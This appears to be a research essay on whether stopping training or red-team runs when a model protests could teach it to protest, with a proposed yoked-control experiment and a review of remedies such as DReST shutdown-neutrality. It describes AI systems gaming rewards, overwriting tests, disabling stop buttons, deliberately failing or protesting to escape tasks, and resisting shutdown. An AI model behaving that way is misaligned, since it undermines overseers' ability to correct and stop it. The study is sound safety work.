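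Early stops helped for two reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. First, the character earned a reward at every step for resembling the recording, and that reward was never negative, so an early stop meant losing the reward from the rest of the episode. Without early stops, the character could fall over and still collect reward by miming the movement on the ground. Second, the character fell constantly early in training, and without early stops most of its training data would have shown it struggling on the floor, from which it rarely got up.

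*DeepMimic* used a fixed rule for stopping. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *The Courage to Stop*, proposed one that adapts to the agent's progress. At each step, the software compares Q, the agent's estimate of the return still to come, with the median estimate at the same step in recent episodes. When that median is positive, the software stops the episode and starts a new one if

Q < ω × median Q.

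Here ω is the usual size of the error in the agent's estimates at that step, divided by the error's current size. A large error suggests the agent still has something to learn, so it lowers the threshold for continuing. If the median estimate is 10 and the error is twice its usual size, the threshold falls to 5, and an attempt with an estimate of 7 continues. If the error is its usual size, the threshold stays at 10 and the same attempt stops.

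In a maze with long dead ends, a standard agent's score fell to about 60 out of 100 as the route grew longer, while an agent with the stopping rule did almost as well as before. The rule also improved several standard algorithms on simulated movement tasks, and it sped up training by about 30% on one task learned from images. But scores varied more between runs with the rule. An agent could also return to the same unproductive behaviour immediately after a reset, because its policy had not changed, so the researchers made its actions more random when the rule kept ending its runs early.

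The pseudocode that Liu and colleagues published doesn't record these stops as endings, so the agent doesn't learn that stopping is worth zero. The improvement comes mainly from what the agent practises. Similarly, if a developer stopped training runs whenever a model sounded distressed, the model would get less practice at carrying on after a setback, even if the score for stopping were neutral.

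### Removing tasks that teach nothing

Developers also change the curriculum by dropping whole tasks. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score, but those attempts still use as much computing power as any others. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group of attempts "degenerate".

*DAPO* deals with this by drawing extra tasks. The software makes 16 attempts at each task, discards those where all 16 were right or all 16 were wrong, and keeps drawing until the batch is full. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50% when the researchers added this step. This was the largest gain from any single change, but the step was added last and its effect may have depended on the earlier changes. The filter works on one batch at a time, so a discarded task can come up again later.

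Dropping a task when a model fails every attempt doesn't teach the model to fail hard tasks, because the filter only removes updates that were already zero. Suppose one attempt in 16 succeeds, and the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The group's mean reward is −0.875, so the success has an advantage of +1.875 and each failure has −0.125. If all 16 attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero with or without the filter. Cursor's filter for Composer, by contrast, removed attempts that would otherwise have earned a penalty.

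A developer could also permanently remove hard tasks, perhaps because the model never solves them or sounds distressed when it tries. Failing or protesting now would then lead to easier tasks later. But an ordinary update doesn't reinforce failing or protesting for that later benefit, because an attempt's advantage doesn't include rewards from later episodes.

This protection depends on where the episode ends. If a developer treated a long session of several tasks as one episode, a model could learn to reach an easier task by failing or protesting, as the Road Runner agent did by dying.

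### When selection rewards what training ignores

A model can stand to gain from later episodes even if its training updates don't take that gain into account. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. The paper shows that changing the training method can reveal such an incentive, even when the rewards stay the same.

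In their test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero so that each update counted only the current reward. Ordinary policy-gradient agents almost always learned to defect.

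The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. An agent that had been cooperating had a higher score when the software compared agents, so it was more likely to be copied. This selection between agents favoured cooperating even though the updates within each agent's training still favoured defecting.

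This can also happen without selection. In three of five runs that used Q-learning alone, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it mostly tried cooperating just after it had cooperated, when any action would have earned a higher reward. It then wrongly credited the higher reward to its current choice to cooperate.

Dropping failed tasks could lead a developer to select a model that gives up on hard ones. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and stops giving a copy any task it keeps failing. One copy solves 90% of its easy tasks and 20% of its hard ones, for an average of 55%. The other gives up on the hard tasks, so they are dropped, and it averages 90% on the easy tasks that remain. If the developer keeps the copy with the higher average, it keeps the one that gave up. The advantage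 disappears if the developer tests both copies on the same tasks.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that one agent's sacrifice benefited another. The swaps brought cooperation close to its normal level in most of their simple tests. They didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the recommendation system change its users' interests faster and further.

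A model that reasons about its own training could also deliberately fail a task to influence what comes next. *Shallow Beliefs* cites recent work on models that protect their goals or underperform in response to attempts to modify them.

### What a red-team run leaves behind

A red-team run usually doesn't change a model's weights, but its results can influence which version a developer releases, and stopping runs early could bias that selection. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of misbehaving at each turn, which gives it about a 45% chance of misbehaving at least once in 30 turns. If its expressions of distress lead testers to stop after 10 turns, that chance falls to about 18%, and the model looks safer than an equally risky version that expresses no distress and completes all 30.

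A developer who compared the two versions by the share of runs in which each misbehaved would tend to release the one that protests. Choosing this way can't create a habit that neither version has, but if the developer builds the next model from the released one, the habit of protesting could carry over.

A dropped task can affect later behavior more directly through an agent's memory. If an agent keeps a note that a tester cancelled a task after an objection, it might object again on its next hard task. Deleting the note would remove its influence, unless the agent's later sessions had already become training data. Notes that many agents share could also spread the lesson from one session to all of them.

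### Does text about AI behaviour change later models?

Transcripts can enter later models' training data, either directly or through articles and papers that quote them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that text predicting misaligned AI could be self-fulfilling, because models might learn from it how AI systems are expected to behave. It suggested filtering such text out of training data, though this could make models less useful for safety research.

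Hu, Wright and colleagues later tested this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* by training models on invented documents. One set said that Claude often games its rewards, but gave no examples. After training on it, the largest model in their main series gamed its rewards in 9.1% of test tasks, up from 4.7%. Documents saying that Claude never does this lowered the rate to 3.5%.

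Realistic further training removed the worst effects, such as rare attempts to overwrite the tests in coding problems. But the documents may have had a lasting influence that didn't show at first. In a follow-up, the researchers gave models further training that left very little reward-seeking, then placed them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. Models trained on documents saying that Claude games its rewards became substantially more reward-seeking than the others.

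In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was invented stories and articles about AI behaviour. The researchers then gave the models two sets of questions. Each question described a scenario with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not those in the second, which came from textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

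| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and part of it lasted. After the models were trained further as assistants and prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on those documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The harmful documents had no such lasting effect, and the model trained on them ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

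These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the effect was much weaker in a more realistic test. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, then trained it to reason. The documents still affected its answers to similar questions, but by less. In chat tests, there was no consistent difference between models trained on documents about good AI behaviour and models trained on documents about bad AI behaviour. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly from those of a model trained on neither.

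None of these experiments used documents about how runs end, though some of their tests touched on the subject. Some of Tice and colleagues' questions were about avoiding shutdown, and in one of OpenAI's tests, a model threatened with replacement could blackmail someone. Both tests concern whether a model tries to prevent an ending, so they don't show whether reading about successful protests would teach a model to cause one.

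### Why transcripts might matter more than descriptions

A red-team transcript shows a model acting, whereas most of the documents in these experiments describe AI behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that examples have more influence than descriptions. They trained models on documents about a fictional shipping service whose dispatchers follow a charter of rules. With one model, this raised compliance from 19% to 53% on two rules that later training never demonstrated. The gain was smaller when the researchers replaced examples of models following those two rules with descriptions.

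A few examples late in training can also outweigh much more earlier training on documents. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so asking the model what it valued would not have revealed the change.

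Documents and examples can also reinforce each other. Anthropic trained two Qwen models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Misaligned behaviour in agent tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Either kind of training alone had a much smaller effect. Stories about models that get out of tasks by protesting might similarly have little effect until a model also trains on examples.

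Training on a model's text can pass on traits that aren't obvious from the text. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences. When the researchers trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 on that model's answers to questions about itself, the copies also became misaligned, mainly in tests where they acted as agents. Training on answers from the ordinary GPT-4.1 did not have a similar effect. So if a developer removes explicit protests from transcripts and trains a later model on them, that model might still pick up some of the earlier model's habits.

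Models could learn the wrong lesson even from transcripts of good behaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models can carry behaviour from examples where it is appropriate into situations where it isn't. A model trained on transcripts in which Claude rightly leaves an abusive conversation might also leave one that is merely difficult. Transcripts also show how testers behave, and *Social Priors* (2026) finds that descriptions of the people who use AI affect how much a model trusts and cooperates. A model that read many transcripts of testers giving in to protests might expect people in general to give in.

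How much stopped tests and dropped tasks shape a later model depends on how many of their transcripts it trains on and when. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. At 20,000 tokens per red-team transcript, that is about 3,000 transcripts, all showing the same pattern. A few published transcripts among hundreds of billions of tokens would probably have little effect. A few hundred in a small fine-tuning set could have much more, especially if nothing else in the set showed the model how to respond to a hard task.

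## How could one tell whether protest has been reinforced?

Suppose a developer finds that a model protests more on hard tasks after training than before, and that many runs with protests ended early. The transcripts can't show whether the stops reinforced the protests, because hard tasks cause both. Psychologists have the same problem with children who hit themselves or throw tantrums during lessons. A teacher's notes may show that lessons usually stop after a tantrum, but that doesn't prove the child has tantrums to stop the lesson.

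Such notes are often misleading. Rinaldi, Mayart and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory Processing Profiles and Observed Behaviour*, cite studies that checked conclusions from observation against experiments on the same people. In one, the two methods agreed for only 1 of 6 people who injured themselves. In another, the consequence observers saw most often sustained the behaviour in only 3 of 12 cases. The main source of error was attention, which was the most common consequence for eight people but sustained the behaviour in only two. Adults tend to rush over when a child gets hurt, whatever the reason for the behaviour, and a tester may similarly close a session after an upsetting message.

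### Changing what follows the behaviour

Psychologists deal with this through functional analysis, in which they change what happens before and after a behaviour and measure how often it occurs. The standard version comes from *Toward a Functional Analysis of Self-Injury*, which Brian Iwata and colleagues published in 1982 and reprinted in 1994. They observed nine young people with developmental disabilities in repeated short sessions. In one type of session, an adult set tasks and paused them for 30 seconds whenever the child self-injured. In others, the adult responded to self-injury with concern, the child was alone, or the child could play without demands. Six of the nine consistently injured themselves more in one type of session. For some of them, it was the session with tasks, which suggests that they injured themselves to escape demands.

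Carr and Durand (1985), in *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*, used a similar assessment to choose a treatment. They found that children misbehaved most when adults paid them little attention or when tasks were difficult. They then taught four children to ask for attention, help or both, and problem behaviour fell. They explained that misbehaviour and a spoken request can serve the same purpose, so strengthening the request weakens the misbehaviour. Dawson, Zangrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands*, likewise say the new request is meant to replace the misbehaviour by getting the person the same result.

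A tester could try a functional analysis on a trained model by using prompts that describe supervision differently. The tester could tell the model in one condition that a person is reading and can end the run, and in another that nobody will read anything until the run is over. If the model protests more in the first condition, its protests depend on having an audience.

But a child can learn from one session to the next, whereas a model's weights stay fixed during a test. The test would therefore reveal something the model had already learned, perhaps from human writing about people who plead and are excused. To find out whether reinforcement learning contributed, the tester would need to repeat the test on a copy of the model saved before that training.

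The tester could also follow Carr and Durand and let the model end the task with a plain request. If the model protests to get out of tasks, it should use the request instead. A second request that brings only encouragement should reduce protest less. The result could still be ambiguous, because a model that leaves at turn three has no chance to protest at turn five. It may also leave tasks it could have finished. Ferris, Howard and colleagues (2025), in *Chaining Differential Reinforcement of Compliance and Functional Communication Training*, found that teaching people to make requests reduced problem behaviour more than rewarding compliance did, but led to less compliance.

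### Giving two subjects the same endings

A yoked control separates the effect of an ending from the effect of controlling it. Two subjects get the same endings, but only one can cause them.

*From helplessness to controllability* describes the best-known example, which two graduate students discovered by accident. Dogs given 64 shocks, each paired with a tone, later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different box. Either the shocks themselves or the dogs' lack of control over them could have caused this.

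To find out which, Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, compared three groups of eight dogs. The first group received 64 shocks in a harness and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The second, "yoked" group received shocks of the same average length, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks in the harness. A day later, all the dogs had ten trials in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier.

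The dogs that had controlled the shocks failed to escape in an average of 2.63 of the ten trials, about the same as the dogs with no earlier shocks (2.25). The yoked dogs failed in an average of 7.25, and six of the eight failed in at least nine. Since the two shocked groups had received equal amounts of shock, the researchers concluded that the difference came from whether the dogs had been able to control it. They say an animal lacks control when a shock is equally likely to end whether or not the animal responds. In the earlier formula for protest, this means that s, the amount by which protesting raises the chance of a stop, is zero.

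Their second experiment is closer to the question about protest, because it tested whether a habit carries over to a place where it doesn't work. Some dogs first learned to end shocks by jumping the barrier. The researchers then put them in the harness, where nothing they did had any effect. These dogs pressed the panel more than dogs with no earlier experience, and more than dogs that had received shocks of the same length in the box but couldn't end them. So the dogs tried harder in the new place because they had been able to end the earlier shocks, not because those shocks had ended.

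*Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype* notes later evidence that the yoked dogs may have failed because the shocks were unpredictable, rather than because the dogs couldn't control them. A dog that can end a shock also knows when it will end. An experiment on protest would also need to separate control from predictability.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody has used a yoked control to study protest in a language model, so this design is a proposal. Researchers would train a small open-weight model on multi-turn tasks that it usually fails, giving it +1 for success and −1 for failure. A separate program would flag protests using a definition fixed in advance.

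Most of the models that Soligo and colleagues tested rarely expressed strong frustration, so researchers running the experiment might need to choose a Gemma model or first train another model on a few examples of protest. The episodes should also be long enough for protest to appear, and eight turns would be reasonable. The average frustration score of Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and on ordinary user requests no model reached 5 before the third turn.

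The researchers would train separate copies of the model in four arms:

- **Stops after protest:** the software ends an attempt as soon as the model protests.
- **Yoked stops:** each copy has a partner in the first arm. On each task, the software stops the same number of attempts at the same turns as it did for the partner, whatever the model has written.
- **Random stops:** the software stops the same total number of attempts, but spreads the stops at random over all tasks and turns.
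- **No stops:** every attempt runs to its end.

Seligman and Maier set the length of each yoked shock to the other group's average. In this experiment, the software should copy each stop individually, because averaging would lose the task and turn of each stop. It should randomly choose which of the yoked model's attempts to stop, so that protesting doesn't change the chance of a stop.

Each arm with stops would have three versions: one scores stopped attempts as 0, one scores them as failures (−1), and one drops them from training. The arm without stops needs only one, so there are ten combinations.

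| Possible reason for more protest | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Protest pays because it ends the attempt | More protest with stops after protest than with yoked stops if stops score 0, a smaller difference if they are dropped, and less protest if they count as failures |
| The model wrongly links protest with stops that happen on hard tasks | More protest with yoked stops than with random stops |
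| Stops deprive the model of practice at recovering from failure | More protest in all three arms with stops than in the arm without them |
| Failing hard tasks increases distress | A similar rise in all four arms |

The scoring arithmetic predicts the pattern in the first row. Several of these causes could operate together, so the most important comparison is between stops after protest and yoked stops. If protest rose equally in both arms, the researchers would have no evidence that control over the ending had reinforced it.

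The two arms would still differ, because stops after protest would mostly end attempts that were already failing, while yoked stops would also end some that were about to succeed. The yoked model might therefore learn less about the tasks, fail more often and so protest more. This would hide some of the effect of reinforcement. Testing both models on puzzles with no solution would help, because both would fail every time.

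The researchers could test whether predictability matters by adding a version of the yoked arm in which the model is told in the prompt when each stop will come. If this didn't change how much the model protested later, unpredictability would be a poor explanation for the gap between the main arms.

### Testing after the stops have ceased

The researchers should compare protest rates after training, with the weights frozen, the stops turned off and every test episode running for eight turns. Rates during training are not comparable, because an attempt in the first arm ends at its first protest, while a model in the arm without stops has all eight turns in which to protest. The program that flags protests should have no information about which arm a transcript came from.

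The test tasks should differ from the training tasks, as the harness differed from the box with the barrier. If the models were trained on coding problems, the test could use number puzzles and writing tasks, each in easy and impossible versions. More protest on only the impossible tasks would fit the idea that the model learned to escape difficulty. If protest also rose on the easy tasks, that would suggest the model had learned to protest in general.

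The researchers could also continue training some copies without stops to see whether protest fades. It might persist, because once protest no longer affects the ending, training would discourage it only if it lowered the model's reward, for example by using up turns the model needed to solve the task.

### How many episodes and training runs?

Suppose the model protests in 2% of test episodes after yoked stops, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 4% after stops that follow protest. They want an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If every episode were independent, the number needed in each arm would be

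n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two protest rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. This gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 episodes per arm.

The effect would be easier to detect in a model that protests more often. If protest started at 20%, the same proportional change in its odds would raise it to about 34%, and 160 episodes per arm would be enough to detect the change. Training would also reinforce protest faster, because q(1 − q) is about eight times as large at 20% as at 2%.

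But episodes from the same trained model are not independent, because they share the effects of chance in its training. With one model per arm, 1,140 episodes from each could show that the two models differ, but not that the stops caused the difference. Two models trained identically except for the random seed that determines which actions they sample might differ just as much. The training run is therefore the independent unit, and each arm needs several runs with different seeds.

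The number of runs needed per arm depends on how much the protest rate varies between runs in the same arm, which nobody has measured. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, the researchers would need about eight runs per arm, with 500 test episodes each, to detect a rise from 2% to 4%. Even with unlimited test episodes, they would need about six.

Eight training runs for each of the ten combinations would make 80. A smaller first experiment would compare only stops after protest with yoked stops, both scored 0, which takes 16 runs. The arithmetic predicts the largest rise here, and the results would show how much runs vary before anyone started the rest.

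### Checking existing logs

Developers could learn something sooner by checking in their existing logs whether protest makes a stop more likely. They would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty, as this invented example shows.

| Tasks | Runs with protest | Of these, stopped | Runs without protest | Of these, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 80 (40%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Easy | 100 | 5 (5%) | 9,900 | 495 (5%) |
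| All | 300 | 85 (28%) | 10,700 | 815 (8%) |

Across all tasks, testers stopped runs with protest almost four times as often as runs without it, but only because most protests came on hard tasks, where testers stopped runs more often anyway. When hard and easy tasks are counted separately, protest made no difference to how often testers stopped a run in either group.

An audit should also match runs by how far they had got, because a longer run gives the model more chances to protest. For each protest, the developer could find other attempts at the same task that were still going at that turn, with as many failures but no protest so far. The developer would then compare how often a person or monitor stopped each kind of run within the next two turns, leaving out runs that hit a fixed limit.

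If a model protested in 300 runs and nobody stopped any of them soon afterward, the true rate of stops after protest would probably be below 1%, so training on those runs could hardly have reinforced protest through stops. Protest could still have become more common for other reasons, such as a grader that gives apologetic replies higher scores.

A higher stop rate after protest would be harder to interpret, even at matched difficulty. The tester may have stopped the run because of something the log doesn't record, such as the model repeating a useless approach. The stop rate also wouldn't show whether the developer trained on those runs or how they were scored. If the developer trained on them and stopping scored better than continuing, the next step would be to compare copies of the model saved before and after that training. More protest in the later copy would be consistent with reinforcement,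 but the developer would need a training run with yoked stops to rule out the effects of other things the model learned in between.

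## How can a run be stopped without teaching the wrong lesson?

A developer can make stops safer before there is proof that a model has learned to protest. In the earlier formula, q(1 − q) × s × (V_stop − V_go), the push toward protest disappears if stops don't depend on protest (s is zero) or if being stopped is worth the same as going on (V_stop equals V_go). Most remedies are meant to create one of these conditions, and each has a drawback.

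### Estimating what the run would have earned

Bootstrapping gives a stopped run the score it would probably have reached. Most language-model training has no learned value estimate, so that score has to come from another source.

One way to estimate the score a stopped run would have reached is to use the model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that generating text only appends tokens to a sequence, so once the model has chosen a token, there is no randomness in how the text changes. A developer can therefore save the transcript when the run is stopped, have the model continue it several times with nobody watching, and average the final scores.

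In the earlier example, a stopped attempt had a 2% chance of success, and going on was worth −0.96. If eight continuations are run from that point, there is about an 85% chance that all of them fail, which gives an estimate of −1. If one succeeds, the estimate is −0.75. Any single estimate is rough, but over many stops they average out to the right value.

The main drawback is the computing power required, since eight continuations can take longer than the original attempt. Continuing an agent's run also requires a saved copy of its files and running programs, and continuing a conversation requires someone to play the user. The technique is easier to use in mathematics. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a method that trains a model partly on chains of reasoning that the software has cut short and then completed, although the method's purpose is to shorten reasoning.

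A process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning, could forecast an attempt's outcome using fewer resources. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which scores only the finished answer. But a step can look sensible in an attempt that is bound to fail, so a developer would have to check the step scores against the results of completed attempts before using them as forecasts.

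### Leaving the run out

Masking needs no estimate, but it can make the masked ending more common, as it did with length caps and with Composer's broken tool calls. El Mhamdi and colleagues worked out a case in which masking is safe. Their method drops only the steps at which someone intervened and keeps the rest of the run. This doesn't bias learning if the chance of an intervention depends only on the situation and the action taken, not on what happened next. Under that condition, the method would also keep Bob's car from learning to tailgate, as long as each car receives a signal whenever anyone intervenes.

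Masking is misleading when a command's outcome triggers the stop. Suppose a command deletes important files one time in five, and a supervisor stops every run in which that happens. If the developer drops the steps with deletions from training, the command works every time in the remaining data.

Language models usually get their reward at the end of a run, so if a run is stopped early, the developer generally has to drop all of it. That is safe only if the stop had nothing to do with how the run was going. Even random interruptions, such as power cuts, can fail this condition because they hit long runs more often. With a 1% chance of a crash each minute, about 10% of ten-minute runs would be lost, compared with 45% of hour-long ones. Training would then reinforce a slow method less often than a quick one that worked equally well. Restarting from the last saved state avoids this.

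### Choosing the stopping time in advance

If software picks the stopping turn at random before the run begins, nothing the model writes can change it, so s is zero. The drawback is that nobody can stop the run in response to what happens. Suppose the stop is equally likely to come at any of 30 turns, and a run goes wrong at turn 5. If it hasn't stopped by then, it will last another 13 turns on average.

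Waiting a random number of turns after a protest before stopping the run doesn't solve this. The protest still causes the stop, and the delay doesn't weaken the credit the protest receives, because language-model training usually gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

Random stops also need a sensible score, because scoring a stopped run as a failure gives the model a reason to hurry even though the stops don't depend on its behaviour. Suppose each turn has a 5% chance of ending the run, a stopped run scores 0 and a success scores 1. A solution that takes 10 turns has about a 60% chance of finishing, while one that takes 20 turns has about a 36% chance.

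In this case, random stops have the same average effect as discounting later rewards, and discounting makes language models finish sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that discounting shortened answers to mathematics problems without lowering accuracy on average. *ProCredit* (2026) found that discounting made multi-turn agents take fewer turns but also lowered their accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks.

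### Modelling the person who stops the run

Sometimes a developer wants an agent to learn from stops, because they show what a person objects to. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an agent whose episodes an observer can end, such as a self-driving car with a nervous passenger. They assume that each action adds a hidden cost to the observer's running total, C. The chance of a stop at each step is

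1 / (1 + e^(b − C)),

where b represents the observer's patience. If b is 4, the chance is about 2% when C is 0, 27% when C is 3 and 73% when C is 5. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

The agent never sees the costs, but it can infer them, because every step that passes without a stop is evidence too. The researchers' practical method, TermPG, repeats these steps:

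1. The agent acts, and the software cuts the record into short windows, labelling each by whether it ended in a stop.
2. Three networks learn to predict the costs from these windows. The software uses the lowest of the three predictions, so that the agent doesn't avoid actions it has barely tried.
3. The agent receives the predicted total as part of its input. Training discounts each future reward by the predicted chance that the episode will last long enough to collect it.

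The researchers tested TermPG in a driving game, Backseat Driver, where the agent earns rewards for overtaking cars on a five-lane road. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the coins scattered on the road, but nobody told the agent. For another, five people watched recordings and stopped the driving when they saw "continual discomfort". The researchers trained a model on 512 of these stops and used it as the passenger. The table gives average rewards.

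| Training method | Passenger who dislikes coins | Passenger modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Policy gradient with a fixed penalty for being stopped | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG without the adjusted discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Results varied by more than a point between training runs, so the advantage over a fixed penalty is clear with the coins but not with the passenger modelled on people. TermPG also trained 67% more slowly. Unlike the lander that Pronovost and colleagues trained only to avoid stops, this agent also earned a reward for its task, so it couldn't do well just by avoiding stops.

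TermPG would be a bad choice for a model that might gain from being stopped. In the driving game, rewards are never negative, so the agent uses its predictions of what will get it stopped to keep going. If wrong answers scored −1 and stops scored 0, the same predictions would help a failing model get itself stopped. Tennenholtz and colleagues also warn that people could mislead an agent by stopping it maliciously.

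A developer could hide the predictions from the model and use them to correct for masking. A run that had a 50% chance of being stopped but survived would count double, to stand in for a similar run that the developer dropped. This works only if some runs of each kind survive, so it fails if testers stop every run in which the model protests.

### Carrying on in a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the agent. When an operator presses a robot's stop button, the software switches the agent to sensor data from a virtual copy of its surroundings and sends the agent's commands to a virtual body. The operator can then move the real robot to safety while the agent continues to earn simulated reward.

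Returning control to the agent takes more care, because the robot may now be far from its work. A non-learning copy of the agent steers the robot until it reaches a place with the highest reward the agent has ever received. The software then reconnects the learning agent, so the journey back never counts as a loss in its learning.

Riedl and Harrison tested this in a small grid where an agent earned 10 points for each step in a goal cell and lost a point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a stop button, which the agent could disable. When training used ordinary interruptions, the agent learned to disable the button and scored 9,945 points. With the simulation, it left the button alone and scored 9,967, the maximum, although the robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps away from the goal. When the researchers skipped the careful return, the score fell to 9,758. When they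 also moved the button and removed the penalty for being outside the goal, the agent learned to disable the button every time.

The simulation has to be as difficult as the real task. Riedl and Harrison point out that if the simulation is easier, the agent may learn to get itself interrupted. For a coding agent, a developer can copy the files and programs almost exactly, but a simulated user may be more patient or easier to satisfy than a real one.

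This remedy works by deceiving the agent about whether it has been stopped. Riedl and Harrison accept that it is not guaranteed to work if the agent can inspect and change its own code. A language model might also read about the practice and come to doubt real stop messages. If a stop is meant to spare a model possible suffering, the method defeats that purpose because the same difficult exchange continues out of sight. Estimating a score by continuing the transcript eight times defeats it too, because that also prolongs the exchange.

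### Making an agent indifferent to when it stops

A different approach trains the agent to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) call their version Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). They mainly want to prevent agents from resisting shutdown, but they also want to avoid a preference for shorter runs, because an agent with that preference might misbehave on purpose to get itself shut down. This concern is similar to the worry about protest.

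In their gridworlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the run. It plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of run lengths available, and a is the number of earlier attempts that had the length the agent has now chosen. m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length.

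Suppose a short run gives the agent time to reach a coin worth 2, while pressing the button gives it time to reach one worth 4. Dividing by m makes both worth 1, so the larger coin gives the agent no reason to stay longer. With λ = 0.9, the first attempt earns 1. The second earns 0.95 if it is the same length as the first and 1.05 if it isn't. Always choosing the same length therefore earns 1.95 in total. The agent can't deliberately alternate because it can't remember what it did last time. Its best option is to choose at random, which earns an average total of 2.00.

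Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks this way and tested them on new grids. The DReST agents varied the length of their runs, although not quite evenly, while agents with ordinary rewards almost always chose the same length in a given grid. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 64% to 67% for the agents with ordinary rewards. The researchers suggest that choosing lengths at random kept the agents from relying too much on the training grids.

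A later account of the work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, the models chose between short and long versions of tasks such as writing a policy memo, and each version had a better and a worse result. On new tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long version fell from 99.5% to 49%, and Llama's fell from 79% to 50%. Both almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

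In a harder test, the models could accept a lower score to make a late shutdown more likely. In one prompt, a model writing a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a speech that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with one that scores 9. It can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers either score by one point. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximizes expected score should do it. A model that is neutral about how long it runs should not, because its speech would be worse whenever the shutdown came. DReST training lowered the average probability of making this trade from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

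These are good results for a small amount of training, but the models were choosing from written options, not working through long tasks. The tests also covered only attempts to delay shutdown, so they don't show whether DReST would prevent protests meant to end a run early. The theory rules out only giving something up to change the length of a run. When changing the shutdown time required no sacrifice, Qwen was close to indifferent, which suggests that DReST might not discourage a protest that also required none. Llama, however, became reluctant to change the shutdown time even when doing so would have improved its work at either length.

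Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents give up too much. If a run lasts two steps but pressing a button adds three more, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many extra coins the longer run offers. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. They expect neutral agents to be useful in realistic settings, where the agents can't simply choose how long to run, but they have not yet tested this.

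Language models may also be bad at choosing at random. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that even leading models do badly when asked to sample from simple distributions. DReST trains the probabilities directly, which seems to avoid the problem for multiple-choice answers. Keeping the choice random may be harder when a model reasons at length before choosing.

### Scoring an exit neutrally

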